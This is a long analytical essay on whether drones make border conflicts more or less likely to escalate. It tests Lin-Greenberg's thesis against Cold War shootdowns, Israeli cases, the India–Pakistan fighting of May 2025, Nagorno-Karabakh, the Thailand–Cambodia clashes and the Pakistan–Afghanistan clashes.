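Lin-Greenberg's book also draws on American reconnaissance during the Cold War and on Israeli drone operations. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone.

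The American drone flights over China that Lin-Greenberg describes in his dissertation are better evidence because they actually took place. China claimed to have shot down five American drones by the end of April 1965, and more than 30,000 people reportedly came to see the wreckage in Beijing. The Air Force had decided in advance neither to confirm nor to deny such losses, and the United States kept to that policy despite the Chinese publicity.

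Losing a crew can create a need for rescue that losing a drone does not. In February 1968 Chinese fighters shot down one of two unarmed US Navy aircraft that had strayed near the island of Hainan. The Navy proposed sending a rescue helicopter with fighter cover. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed the plan, putting the chance that it would lead to a conflict with China at perhaps 60 per cent. President Lyndon Johnson instead sent a search plane that stayed just outside Chinese airspace. The main danger came from the rescue rather than from any wish for revenge, which helps to explain why two of the three crewed teams in the wargames sent troops across a border.

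Removing the crew is only one way to make the loss of an aircraft easy to ignore. Between 1962 and 1965 China shot down four U-2s that Taiwan's pilots were flying in partnership with the United States. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the arrangement allowed Washington "to keep out of this entirely". Washington could stay silent because the pilots were not American.

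American presidents were also slower to retaliate than the wargame teams. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969. Richard Nixon mobilised forces and considered strikes but did not order any, probably because of the war in Vietnam. John F. Kennedy also held back when Soviet officers shot down a U-2 during the Cuban missile crisis. If leaders usually show restraint even after losing a crew, using drones would prevent less escalation than the wargames suggest.

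Israel's record partly fits the thesis. When Sudan announced in 2015 that it had brought down an Israeli drone, Israeli spokespeople declined to comment and Israel took no visible action. "Nobody cares when a drone is lost," an Israeli intelligence officer told Lin-Greenberg. But when Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 in February 2018, Israel launched strikes that reportedly destroyed about half of Syria's air defences, even though the pilot had survived.

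However, that episode began when an Iranian drone entered Israel, and Syria hit the F-16 during the Israeli air strikes that followed. Israel had lost nothing when it destroyed the drone, but it objected to the incursion and attacked the launch site. Iran did not need to retaliate for the crisis to escalate. Remote-controlled restraint predicts how the owner of a lost drone will behave, so it does not cover escalation by the state whose border the drone crossed.

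### When the drone does the killing

The wargames and surveys also provide little evidence about drones that kill people. The shootdown scenarios involved an unarmed drone and tested only how its owner would respond to losing it. Lin-Greenberg claims more broadly in his book that attacks by drones are less likely to offend a state's honour and so less likely to provoke an aggressive response. Testing that claim would require telling some participants that a drone had bombed their base and others that a crewed aircraft had done so, with the same number of deaths.

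The Israeli cases give reason for doubt. In February 1992 an Israeli drone tracked a motorcade carrying Abbas al-Moussawi, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. The plan was to gather intelligence for a later kidnapping, but the drone's information was good enough that the head of the army sought permission to kill al-Moussawi instead. Attack helicopters fired on the motorcade, killing him, his wife and his son. Hezbollah responded by shelling Israel and attacking its embassy in Buenos Aires. In 2012 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, fired rockets into Israel after an Israeli drone operation killed its military chief, Ahmed Jabari.

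In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that such killings can cause escalation. He notes that some analysts think the retaliation was limited and probably killed fewer people than the groups would have killed if Israel had left them alone. That may be right, but nobody can observe what the groups would have done. The argument also addresses whether the killings were worthwhile, not whether drones provoke less anger than other weapons.

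Deaths from an attack can lead a state to retaliate whether or not the attacker risked a pilot. The United States carried out air strikes in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three of its soldiers in January 2024, and Pakistan has also answered drone attacks with air strikes. The book contains little about this kind of war because, as Alnajar points out, its systematic case studies stop in May 2022. It has one sentence on Iran's drone and missile barrage of April 2024 and does not examine Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with one-way attack drones.

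### More incidents, each less dangerous

Suppose that Lin-Greenberg is right about the response to a single shootdown. A border could still become more dangerous if drones caused enough extra incidents. If each incident independently has a probability p of escalating, the chance that at least one of n incidents escalates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The following numbers are illustrative. Ten incidents involving crewed aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of escalating, give a 40 per cent chance of at least one escalation. A hundred drone incidents at 1 per cent each give a 63 per cent chance. The two risks are equal at about 51 drone incidents, so in this example drones reduce the overall risk as long as incidents increase less than about fivefold.

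The size of each escalation also matters. Ten crewed incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of escalating, produce half an escalation on average, and a hundred drone incidents at 1 per cent produce one. If escalation over a drone typically did half as much damage as escalation over a crew, the expected damage would be equal. People who call drones stabilising and people who call them destabilising could therefore agree about each incident and still disagree about the total.

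In reality, earlier incidents affect how governments respond to later ones. Rivals might get used to losing drones, as the United States seems to have done over China. If the risk of escalation were 1 per cent for each of the first 20 incidents and 0.2 per cent for each of the next 80, the overall risk would be only 30 per cent. But a government might lose patience. If the risk were 1 per cent for each of the first 40 incidents and 3 per cent for each of the next 60, the overall risk would be 89 per cent. The most important gap in the experiments is therefore that they don't test repeated losses, since a modest change in how governments respond to them could reverse the conclusion.

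Some evidence suggests that shootdowns would become more common. According to Schleusener, Lin-Greenberg's book finds that decision-makers often see destroying a drone as a low-risk way to signal dissatisfaction. Lin-Greenberg tested this by asking the same 78 officers how they would respond to an armed aircraft approaching a coalition base and ignoring radio calls. About 51 per cent were prepared to shoot it down if it was a drone, and 10 per cent if it was a crewed jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent.

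The officers also interpreted the two aircraft differently, although the threat was the same. Asked to explain their choice, 59 per cent of those facing the drone cited hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 per cent of those facing the jet. In a parallel wargame, teams facing a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or having trouble with the radio. Teams facing a drone were quicker to treat the incursion as deliberate and more likely to skip steps such as warning shots, which a fighter pilot on one team thought would have little effect with nobody aboard to see them. If a state's drone drifts over a border by accident, the rival is therefore more likely to assume hostile intent and has fewer ways to check before firing.

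Combining the two officer experiments gives a rough estimate of the risk per incursion. If we treat the officers' answers as probabilities, the chance that they would shoot down an intruding drone and that officers on the other side would respond with an air strike is 0.51 × 0.21, or about 11 per cent. For a crewed aircraft whose pilot dies, it is 0.10 × 0.57, or about 6 per cent. The public's answers give about 3 per cent for a drone and 2.5 per cent for a crewed aircraft. On these figures, the greater willingness to shoot at drones at least offsets the milder response to losing them.

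The estimate is crude. The intruder was armed and approaching a base, while the aircraft in the retaliation survey was unarmed and in international airspace. Some groups had only about 20 officers. A government that expected retaliation might also decide not to shoot. But the calculation starts with an aircraft that has already crossed the border, so it leaves out any extra flights a state would make because it had no crew to lose.

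## What did drones do in the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025?

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and a military boundary called the Line of Control divides it between them. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement. In early May the two countries, which each have roughly 170 or more nuclear warheads, fought for four days with jets, missiles and artillery. They also used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time.

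The wargames and surveys on drone losses asked people about a single shootdown. In May 2025 India and Pakistan each claimed to have shot down dozens of drones within days, so the fighting gives some idea of what happens after many losses. The record is hard to use because both governments made claims without giving evidence for them. The most careful reconstruction is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, wrote within three weeks of the ceasefire.

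### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

India began with diplomatic and economic measures. On 23 April it suspended the two countries' treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. It reportedly used guided artillery and drone-delivered munitions against the seven sites nearest to Indian-administered Kashmir. It hit the other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur in Pakistan's Punjab province, with air-launched weapons that reportedly included SCALP cruise missiles and glide bombs. Wreckage suggests that it also fired the BrahMos, an Indian-Russian supersonic cruise missile. India had not attacked so deep inside Punjab since the 1971 war. It avoided Pakistani military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory".

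Within hours, Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian jets over Indian territory. Neither air force is known to have sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace during the four days. The Stimson Center suggests that India's restraint may have contributed to the losses, because attacking Pakistan's air defences first would have protected the jets but killed Pakistani soldiers.

At the time, India neither confirmed nor denied losing crewed jets and said that its pilots were safe. Lin-Greenberg's thesis of remote-controlled restraint depends partly on drone losses being easier to keep quiet. But India also said very little about its jet losses, which was easier because the jets had come down on its own side, with no pilots for Pakistan to capture.

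The fighting might have ended there, since India had punished Pakistan for Pahalgam and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India when it attacked. But Pakistani leaders apparently decided that this wasn't enough to deter another Indian attack.

### Two nights of drones

India accused Pakistan of sending drones and missiles towards 15 places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May, and listed the places in a briefing (Consulate General of India, Istanbul, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 08, 2025)*, 2025). Pakistan denied the attack.

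On the morning of 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air defences with Harpy and Harop drones, Israeli-made loitering munitions that can home in on radar signals. It probably used British-made target drones as decoys. India described its response as "in the same domain, with the same intensity" and said it had neutralised an air-defence system in Lahore. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 29 Harops and that four soldiers had been injured in Lahore (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India*, 2025).

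Drone activity the following night was similar but probably larger in scale. India reported 300 to 400 Pakistani drones at 36 locations, from Ladakh in the Himalayas to the Arabian Sea, and an attempted armed drone strike on a military station at Bathinda. India sent armed drones at four Pakistani air-defence sites and said one had destroyed a radar. Pakistan again denied attacking. It had left its civilian airspace open, and India complained that airliners were flying between Karachi and Lahore while Indian gunners were on high alert (Embassy of India, Rabat, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)*, 2025).

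Pakistan's denials leave some doubt about these two nights. Usman Haider, a Pakistani analyst, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* that it is hard to establish whether Pakistan launched any drones before 10 May, when the Indian army first released pictures of wreckage. But videos show Indian air defences firing on both nights. Pakistani sources also told Reuters which drones Pakistan had used, in a report republished by StratNews Global as *India-Pakistan Drone Skirmishes Signal New Era In Regional Military Rivalry*. One of them disputed that India had shot down large numbers on 8 May, which suggests there were some. Pakistan probably did send drones, but India's count is unconfirmed.

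### Missiles on air bases

US Vice President J.D. Vance said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after the US received intelligence that officials described to CNN as alarming, he called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. The call came before the heaviest night of fighting. The content of the intelligence isn't publicly known.

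Soon after midnight on 10 May, Indian air defences intercepted what may have been a Fatah-II, a Pakistani short-range ballistic missile, near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border. India reported missile attacks on its air bases in Punjab after 1:40 am. India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi at about 3 am Indian time, waking people in the nearby capital, Islamabad.

India attacked at least 11 military sites that night. It reportedly sent decoy drones and Harops alongside BrahMos, SCALP and other missiles. Pakistan fired Fatah missiles and sent the Yiha-III, a Turkish-origin one-way attack drone larger than those India had reported earlier. Pakistan's military also said that dozens of its armed drones had hovered over Indian cities, including Delhi, to demonstrate their reach. Its statement, reproduced in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan Army announces conclusion of Operation Bunyanum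 Marsoos* (2025), included no evidence for the claim.

Nur Khan is a little over a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) cites New York Times reporting that American officials became particularly worried after the strike. There is no good evidence that India was trying to hit a nuclear site. But Posen argued during the Cold War that an ordinary air campaign could look like an attack on a rival's nuclear forces, and Pakistani leaders had little time to tell the difference. That morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

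By then Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, was calling both sides. According to an Indian timeline, Pakistan's director general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart on their hotline at 9:15 am and got no answer. They spoke at 1:15 pm and agreed at 3:30 pm to stop fighting. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. India maintains that the two militaries arranged it between themselves, and Pakistan denies having asked for it first.

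Fewer than 200 people died in the four days. More than 50 of them died in firing near the Line of Control, where troops used artillery, mortars and small arms. Drones spread the fighting much further but seem to have killed few people.

The two governments still disagree about most of the numbers. The table compares their claims with the evidence the Stimson Center had found by late May 2025. Pakistan's total for Indian drones comes from its information minister, reported in The Express Tribune's *Number of Indian drones downed by Pakistan reaches 77* (2025).

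| Disputed point | India's account | Pakistan's account | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | Over 100 "terrorists" | 40 civilians | Heavy militant losses unlikely, as Pakistan had warning and reduced numbers at likely targets |
| Indian jets lost on 7 May | Neither confirmed nor denied | Six | Support for up to four |
| Pakistani drones, nights of 7–8 and 8–9 May | 15 places, then 300–400 drones at 36 places | No attack | Videos of Indian air defences firing, but no pictures of drone wreckage from those mornings |
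| Indian drones, 8–9 May | One air-defence system neutralised and one radar destroyed | 77 drones shot down, with partial damage at one site | Drone wreckage in several places |
| Indian strikes, 10 May | 11 military sites hit | Rafiqui air base successfully defended | Damage at most of the air bases, but none visible at Rafiqui or three radar sites |
| Pakistani strikes, 10 May | Limited damage at four air stations | 26 targets hit, including 15 air bases | No clear sign of significant damage |

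### What the drones were for

Some drones were sent to test air defences. When a drone approaches, the crew of an air-defence battery can switch on its radar and fire, which reveals the battery's position to the enemy, or stay silent and risk letting the drone through. Indian officials thought Pakistan probably sent its drones on 8–9 May to test India's defences in this way. The Indian press later described many of them as poor-quality machines that cluttered radar screens while better ones gathered information.

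India used Harpy and Harop drones to attack Pakistani radars. A crew can protect its radar by switching it off, but the crew then can't detect incoming threats, so a Harop can help an air force even if it never hits anything. In the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025), Jahara Matisek of the US Naval War College describes a related method in which one drone provokes a radar into transmitting and another weapon destroys it. According to a Pakistani source, Pakistani crews set up decoy radars for the Harops. They also waited until the drones were nearly out of flying time and had dropped below 3,000 feet, where they were easier to shoot down.

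Large numbers of cheap drones can also use up a defender's missiles. If a battery has 16 missiles and fires two at each target, eight drones will empty it, and it can't fire at whatever comes next. An Indian air force commander said that Pakistan had tried to saturate India's defences in waves. It doesn't seem to have worked, partly because India shot down many of the drones with Cold War anti-aircraft guns connected to modern radars. The guns' shells are much cheaper than missiles and harder to run out of.

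Drones also served a political purpose. Walter Ladwig, a political scientist at King's College London, told Reuters that they let leaders show resolve and satisfy the public without exposing pilots or expensive aircraft. India used them openly, but Pakistan denied its attacks and so lost much of the public credit for retaliating. The Stimson Center reports that some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately on 8 May that their government should have hit back the night before. The denial also made India's reply look like fresh aggression to Pakistanis, and their military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". It probably increased the pressure on Pakistan to do something more visible, even though deniability is supposed to make drones less escalatory.

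### A substitute for larger strikes, or preparation for them?

On one reading, drones gave both governments a way to respond without doing something worse. Basrur (2025), in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*, calls them a lower-level option that states generally use as the least escalatory step. After the cruise missiles and air battle of 7 May, two nights of mostly unsuccessful drone attacks were in some ways a step down. They killed few people and gave American officials time to realise they needed to intervene.

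The other reading is that drones kept the fighting going and widened it. India's first strikes hit nine non-military sites, most of them near Kashmir. By 9 May drones had reached Karachi and Lahore, and India had reported intrusions along its entire western frontier. India was also attacking the radars that would have warned Pakistan of a larger raid. At the 8 May briefing, an Indian journalist asked whether hitting Lahore's air defences would give Indian forces a better chance if the fighting escalated. The foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, declined to discuss operational details.

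Both readings can be true of the same drone. Attacking a radar with a Harop was a smaller act than bombing an air base, but it also made bombing the air base easier. India may have believed it was matching Pakistan's attack, but many Pakistanis would have seen strikes on their two largest cities as much more serious than drones over smaller Indian cities, even if they believed Pakistan had attacked first. If India didn't foresee this, its reply was inadvertent escalation.

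It is less clear that the drones made the missile strikes possible. Haider finds very few confirmed radar hits relative to the number of drones India launched. Indian missiles had also reached their targets on 7 May, before India attacked any air defences. On 10 May, Pakistan doesn't appear to have repeated its earlier success against Indian aircraft. This could be because the drones had weakened its defences, but India could also have learned from its losses and fired from further away.

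India's operational plans would help to establish why it attacked Pakistani radars with drones on 8 and 9 May. If the air force chose those radars because they covered the routes to the bases it hit on 10 May, the drone attacks were preparation. If it planned the base strikes only afterwards, the drone attacks probably began as a limited reply. Pakistani radar logs would show whether crews had switched off their equipment for fear of Harops.

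It is harder to know what Pakistan would have done on the night of 7 May without drones. If it would have fired ballistic missiles straight away, drones delayed a more dangerous exchange, but if it would have settled for shooting down Indian jets, they prolonged a crisis that was nearly over. Records of the options Pakistani leaders considered might show which is more likely, but neither government has much reason to publish such material.

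The public evidence somewhat favors the view that drones widened the conflict. They postponed the larger strikes by about two days but didn't replace them. Indian Air Marshal A.K. Bharti also said India attacked the air bases because of "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. That justification was convenient, but it shows that a government can treat repeated drone attacks as grounds for a much larger response, even when most of them fail.

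### The missile India fired by accident

Three years earlier, on the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile that turned towards Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It travelled 124 kilometres inside Pakistan and spent 3 minutes and 46 seconds in its airspace, according to Pakistani figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. The missile had no warhead and damaged some property but hurt nobody.

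India took 48 hours to confirm that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). Pakistan announced the incident publicly before India did. A 1991 agreement required each air force to investigate accidental airspace violations and inform the other "without delay". The two armies also had a hotline, but India didn't use it.

India first blamed a technical malfunction for its accidental firing of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022. Its air force later found that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box while moving it by road, according to a court filing described in The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. The air force dismissed three officers. The Indian government told the court that the accident could have led to a warlike situation, according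 to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong.

Pakistan's restraint owed much to circumstances. The missile hit nothing important, a ceasefire on the Line of Control had held for a year, and Pakistan was also concerned with Afghanistan and India with China. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) also credits good judgement by leaders on both sides. Pakistan's military said the missile was certainly unarmed and left India to explain it.

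The same missile misfire on the night of 9 May 2025 would have been much more dangerous. India was firing BrahMos missiles on purpose, so Pakistan would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. A 48-hour delay in acknowledging it would have lasted more than half the conflict. A stray drone would have been even harder to recognise as an accident among the hundreds that both sides were reporting. Two years after the original misfire, India and Pakistan still had no agreement to notify each other of cruise missile tests. The Indian government was reluctant to make one because it would have looked like a concession to Pakistani criticism.

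### More drones since the ceasefire

Both countries responded to the fighting by planning to buy more drones. In 2025 an Indian industry association told Reuters that India could spend up to $470 million on them over the next 12 to 24 months, about three times the previous rate. India had already agreed to buy 31 large MQ-9B drones from the United States. Pakistan was assembling the Yiha-III with the Turkish company Baykar, and a Pakistani source said the country could produce one in two or three days. Pakistan's air force wanted more drones partly to avoid risking its best jets, such as its Chinese-made J-10s, of which it had only about 20.

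Two of the 15 people Reuters interviewed expected drone use to increase because small attacks could hit targets without provoking uncontrollable escalation. That belief could be dangerous if it makes leaders more willing to attack first. Ladwig warned that states might send drones into contested or crowded areas where they would not send crewed aircraft.

Indian policy has also become more openly aggressive. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said India would strike militant hideouts across the border again if there were new attacks, and that Pakistan's "nuclear blackmail" would not deter it. This makes the next crisis more likely to start with a military strike. Haider expects both air forces to rely first on long-range missiles that home in on radars, because drones proved too easy to shoot down. India is developing versions with reported ranges of 200 and 300 kilometres. If he is right,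 the next conflict may begin with a serious attempt to destroy the other side's air defences instead of drone exchanges.

Drones have continued to cross the border. India's defence ministry counted 863 intrusions in its 2025–26 report, including nine on the international border in Jammu and Kashmir, according to Kashmir Life's *9 Drone Intrusions Reported Along Jammu Kashmir International Border in 2025-26*. Indian officials say drones carry weapons and narcotics, especially into Indian Punjab, so many of these flights may have more to do with smuggling than with war.

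Other drone flights look more military. Kandhari (2026), in *Drone shot down over Akhnoor, along LoC*, reported that on 31 July 2026 Indian troops shot down a suspected Pakistani drone over a security installation near the Line of Control, and that investigators recovered a memory card. In late August troops fired at several more drones and drove them back. Nanjappa (2026), in *Pakistan ramps up drone activity along LoC amid growing pressure to infiltrate*, reported that by September Indian officials were saying drones were watching troop movements to help militants cross. These reports rely on Indian officials, who often call the drones only "suspected" Pakistani ones.

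## How have drones affected other disputed borders?

India and Pakistan are unusual among states that fight over a border because both have nuclear weapons and large air forces. Elsewhere, drones have often mattered more to one side than to the other. Azerbaijan used them in 2020 to help retake territory it had lost a generation earlier. Cambodia and Afghanistan's Taliban government, which have no working fighter jets, have used drones against neighbours that have many. In October 2024, South Korea flew drones over Pyongyang, and according to two courts, its president wanted North Korea to retaliate.

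Drones could have led these governments to fight, changed the course of the fighting, or made peace harder to keep afterwards. Evidence for one effect isn't evidence for the others, since a side can win battles with drones in a war that would have started without them.

### Azerbaijan's war for Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that nearly all governments recognise as part of Azerbaijan. Armenian forces won control of the region and surrounding districts in a war that ended in 1994 with a ceasefire but no peace treaty. The front line then barely moved until Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. By the time Russia brokered a new ceasefire 44 days later, Azerbaijan had won back much of the lost land and more than 6,000 soldiers had died.

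Azerbaijan first had to overcome Armenia's air defences. It rigged some Antonov An-2s, biplanes of a 1940s design best known as crop dusters, to fly by remote control, and sent them towards the Armenian lines to lure crews into switching on their radars. Radar operators who tracked the planes revealed their positions, and Azerbaijani crews then attacked from a distance with Harops, the Israeli loitering munitions that India later used against Pakistan. Few air forces would have asked pilots to fly the decoys. Azerbaijan lost 11 of them, according to the political scientist Jason Lyall in an essay that Majalla republished as *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*.

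Gaps in the defences let armed drones such as the Turkish-made TB2 circle over Armenian positions. The drones attacked some targets and found others for artillery and rocket launchers. Armenian armour dug in to hide from them, which left it unable to manoeuvre or counterattack. Reserves and supplies were no longer safe on the roads behind the front.

Lyall concluded that cheap armed drones make wars between states more likely. Four years earlier, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had expected drones to have little effect on relations between states, partly because air defences could shoot them down. Lyall countered that an army can accept losing many drones as long as enough get through. He put the price of a TB2 drone at $5 million, compared with about $14 million for a Pantsir, a Russian short-range air-defence system that drones had destroyed in Libya and Syria.

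Comparing the price of one TB2 with that of one Pantsir makes the drone look more cost-effective than it is, because a Pantsir can fire more than once. If a Pantsir shoots down three TB2s before a fourth destroys it, the defender loses slightly less money than the attacker, excluding the cost of missiles, but Armenia did much worse than that.

Lyall's more worrying claim is about the decision to fight. Suppose a state has lost territory that it values at 100 units, and expects a war to recover it to cost 50. With a 35 per cent chance of winning, an attack is worth

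0.35 × 100 − 50 = −15,

so the state leaves the front line where it is. If drones only spare it some crews and aircraft, cutting the cost of war to 40, an attack is still worth −5. But if they raise its chance of winning to 70 per cent, an attack is worth 20 even at the old cost. Lyall expects leaders to be especially tempted if they think the advantage is temporary. If the defender is about to buy jammers and better radars that would push the chance back down to 35 per cent, the state has to attack soon or give up the idea.

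This argument doesn't depend on a government's fear of losing pilots, so it could apply to governments that care little about casualties. It is harder to show that Azerbaijan reasoned this way. Azerbaijan already had Harops in April 2016, when it fought Armenian forces for four days and gained only a few positions. By 2020 it also had TB2s, but much else had changed. Turkey was backing it openly, and oil and gas money had paid for years of rearmament. In July 2020 an Azerbaijani general died in border clashes, and crowds in Baku demanded war.

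Drones probably made Azerbaijan's leaders more confident of a quick victory, but they had wanted the territory back for decades. Lyall writes that drones "do not cause conflict so much as they enable it". He notes that of the next ten countries expected to acquire armed drones, nine had a long-running territorial dispute or an internal war. This is worrying, but it also fits Fuhrmann and Horowitz's finding that territorial disputes lead countries to seek drones.

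Other factors may also explain the victory. Much of Armenia's air defence was old and designed to detect larger, crewed aircraft. Armenian troops often fought from fixed positions that were easy to see from above. Lyall says they could have protected their vehicles by keeping them close to air-defence systems, but the vehicles could then have operated only within those systems' range. Drone footage may also exaggerate what drones did, because drones, unlike howitzers, film their own strikes. Infantry captured the town of Shusha, high above the regional capital, after approaching on foot through wooded hills, and its fall largely decided the war.

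Armenia's old radars help to explain why the drones worked so well. This doesn't mean the drones were unimportant, but it limits how far the lesson applies to other countries. An army that hides its vehicles, spreads out and has modern short-range defences would be much harder to beat this way. A government that overlooks this might try to copy Azerbaijan's victory and start a war that it can't win.

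Azerbaijan's 2020 victory didn't produce a stable truce. Russian peacekeepers arrived that November, but Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in a one-day offensive in September 2023, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled, almost the region's entire Armenian population. In August 2025 the two governments initialled a peace agreement. The renewed fighting therefore brought the conflict much closer to an end, but on Azerbaijan's terms. Drones helped to shift the balance of power in 2020. By 2023 Armenia was weaker and Russia was busy in Ukraine, so Azerbaijan would probably have won without them.

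### Thailand and Cambodia

Thailand and Cambodia disagree about where colonial-era maps put parts of their 800-kilometre border, including those around several centuries-old temples. They fought for five days in July 2025 and for almost three weeks in December.

Thailand and Cambodia both mention drones in their accounts of how the July fighting began. Thailand said that a Cambodian drone was watching its troops near the temple of Ta Muen Thom on the morning of 24 July, shortly before armed Cambodian soldiers approached. Cambodia said that Thai soldiers launched a drone there before they opened fire. A landmine had blown off a Thai soldier's leg the day before, and Thailand had recalled its ambassador. Without that tension, neither flight would have mattered much. Thai troops later dropped small bombs from drones, while Thai F-16s carried out much heavier strikes.

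The July ceasefire broke down mainly over landmines. In *Ceasefire Collapses as Heavy Fighting Erupts along Cambodia-Thailand Border*, an analysis for the International Crisis Group, Wheeler reports that mines wounded 18 Thai soldiers over the following months, seven of whom lost limbs. Cambodia said the mines were left over from earlier wars, but an independent investigation supported Thailand's claim that they were new. Thailand suspended a follow-up agreement in November, and an exchange of gunfire on 7 December restarted the fighting.

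Within days, the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia had spread to at least 16 places along the border and displaced about half a million people. Thai authorities said Cambodia launched thousands of rockets and dozens of attack drones. Thailand reportedly struck targets about 30 kilometres inside Cambodia with aircraft and artillery. The Thai army's chief of staff said the aim was to cripple Cambodia's military so that it couldn't threaten Thailand for "a long time".

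Little of this suggests that drones changed the decision to fight. Thailand was willing to send pilots, probably because Cambodia had little chance of shooting them down. The argument that drones make force more tempting by removing the risk to crews is weaker when the other side's air defences are poor, because crews are then in almost no danger anyway. Drones mattered more to Cambodia, which had no other way to attack from the air, but they were a small addition to its rockets.

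Drones had their clearest effect on the Thai-Cambodian border after the fighting had stopped. On 27 December 2025, the two countries agreed to an immediate ceasefire and a freeze on troop movements. Thailand was to return 18 Cambodian soldiers it had held since July if the ceasefire lasted 72 hours. RNZ's *Thai army accuses Cambodia of violating truce with over 250 drones* (2025) reports that the Thai army said it had detected more than 250 drones entering from Cambodia the next night. The army called this a provocation and a violation of the agreement, and said it might reconsider releasing the prisoners. Cambodia's foreign minister, Prak Sokhonn, described it as "a small issue" about drones that both sides had seen along the border, and said the two governments had agreed to investigate.

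The number of detections may overstate the number of drones. Fifty small drones that each crossed the border five times could produce 250 detections, and a returning drone is hard to tell from a new one in the dark. Fifty drones would still be a lot for the second night of a ceasefire.

Cambodia could also have had a defensive reason to send the drones. It had just agreed to freeze its troops in place, and a drone is the cheapest way to check whether the other side has done the same. But the pictures would be equally useful for aiming rockets if the ceasefire failed. Thai commanders had spent three weeks under rocket fire and could hardly assume that the drones were only there to check on them. If Cambodia thought of the flights as routine and Thailand saw them as preparation for an attack, that is the kind of misreading that produces inadvertent escalation.

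The drone incident had few consequences. Thailand released the 18 soldiers on 31 December, about a day late. It had responded to the drones by putting pressure on Cambodia over the soldiers' release, without firing on anyone, and both governments had a strong interest in keeping the ceasefire. This supports the view that drone incidents are easy to contain, but the evidence is weaker because the ceasefire was only days old and the two armies had just exhausted themselves.

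The truce has remained uneasy. In June 2026 the Thai army was watching Cambodian tank movements and preparing for a possible third round of fighting, according to *Thai army stresses readiness as Cambodian tanks monitored* (The Star, 2026). The same month, Thailand's civil aviation authority judged that tension was easing and lifted most of its limits on drone flights near the border, but kept them in parts of seven provinces, according to the Thai news service RYT9. Observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) visit the sites of alleged violations, but a drone that has flown back leaves them even less to inspect than a landmine does. The observers also have no powers of enforcement, and analysts cited in *Asean monitors* (Beltran, 2026) worry that each side will use them to validate its own propaganda.

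### Pakistan and Afghanistan

Pakistan accuses Afghanistan's Taliban government of sheltering militants, especially the Pakistani Taliban, a separate but closely allied movement that attacks Pakistani security forces. The Afghan government denies this. The two countries fought in October 2025, agreed to a ceasefire and clashed again in February 2026. In March, a Pakistani air strike on Kabul killed more than 400 people. Afghan officials said it hit a drug rehabilitation centre, while Pakistan said it hit military targets.

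Pakistan has modern fighter jets. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan says its forces carried out strikes on Pakistan*, Afghanistan's Taliban government is not known to have a working air force, but experts say it uses small drones to attack along the border.

One exchange between Pakistan and Afghanistan began on 27 June 2026, when gunmen attacked a paramilitary compound in Karachi and killed three people. Pakistan bombed eastern Afghanistan a day or so later. It said it killed 29 militants, while the United Nations counted 28 dead civilians, according to Pakistan Link's *Afghan Taliban Launch Strikes on Border with Pakistan as Tensions Escalate* (2026). Xinhua's *Afghanistan says it carried out airstrikes in Pakistan* (2026) carried statements from both sides. The Afghan defence ministry announced on 1 July that its air force had struck hideouts of the Islamic State group in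 Pakistan and inflicted heavy casualties. Pakistan said it had shot down four "rudimentary" drones and promised an overwhelming response to any further violation.

Pakistan seems to have done little or nothing beyond issuing the warning. Reuters' *Pakistan says it launched air strikes on Afghanistan over drone attacks* (2026) describes the period up to mid-September as nearly three months of relative calm. Afghanistan could tell its people that it had avenged the dead, and Pakistan could tell its own that nothing had got through. Both governments would have found it harder to stop if Afghanistan had attacked with jets and Pakistan had shot down the pilots.

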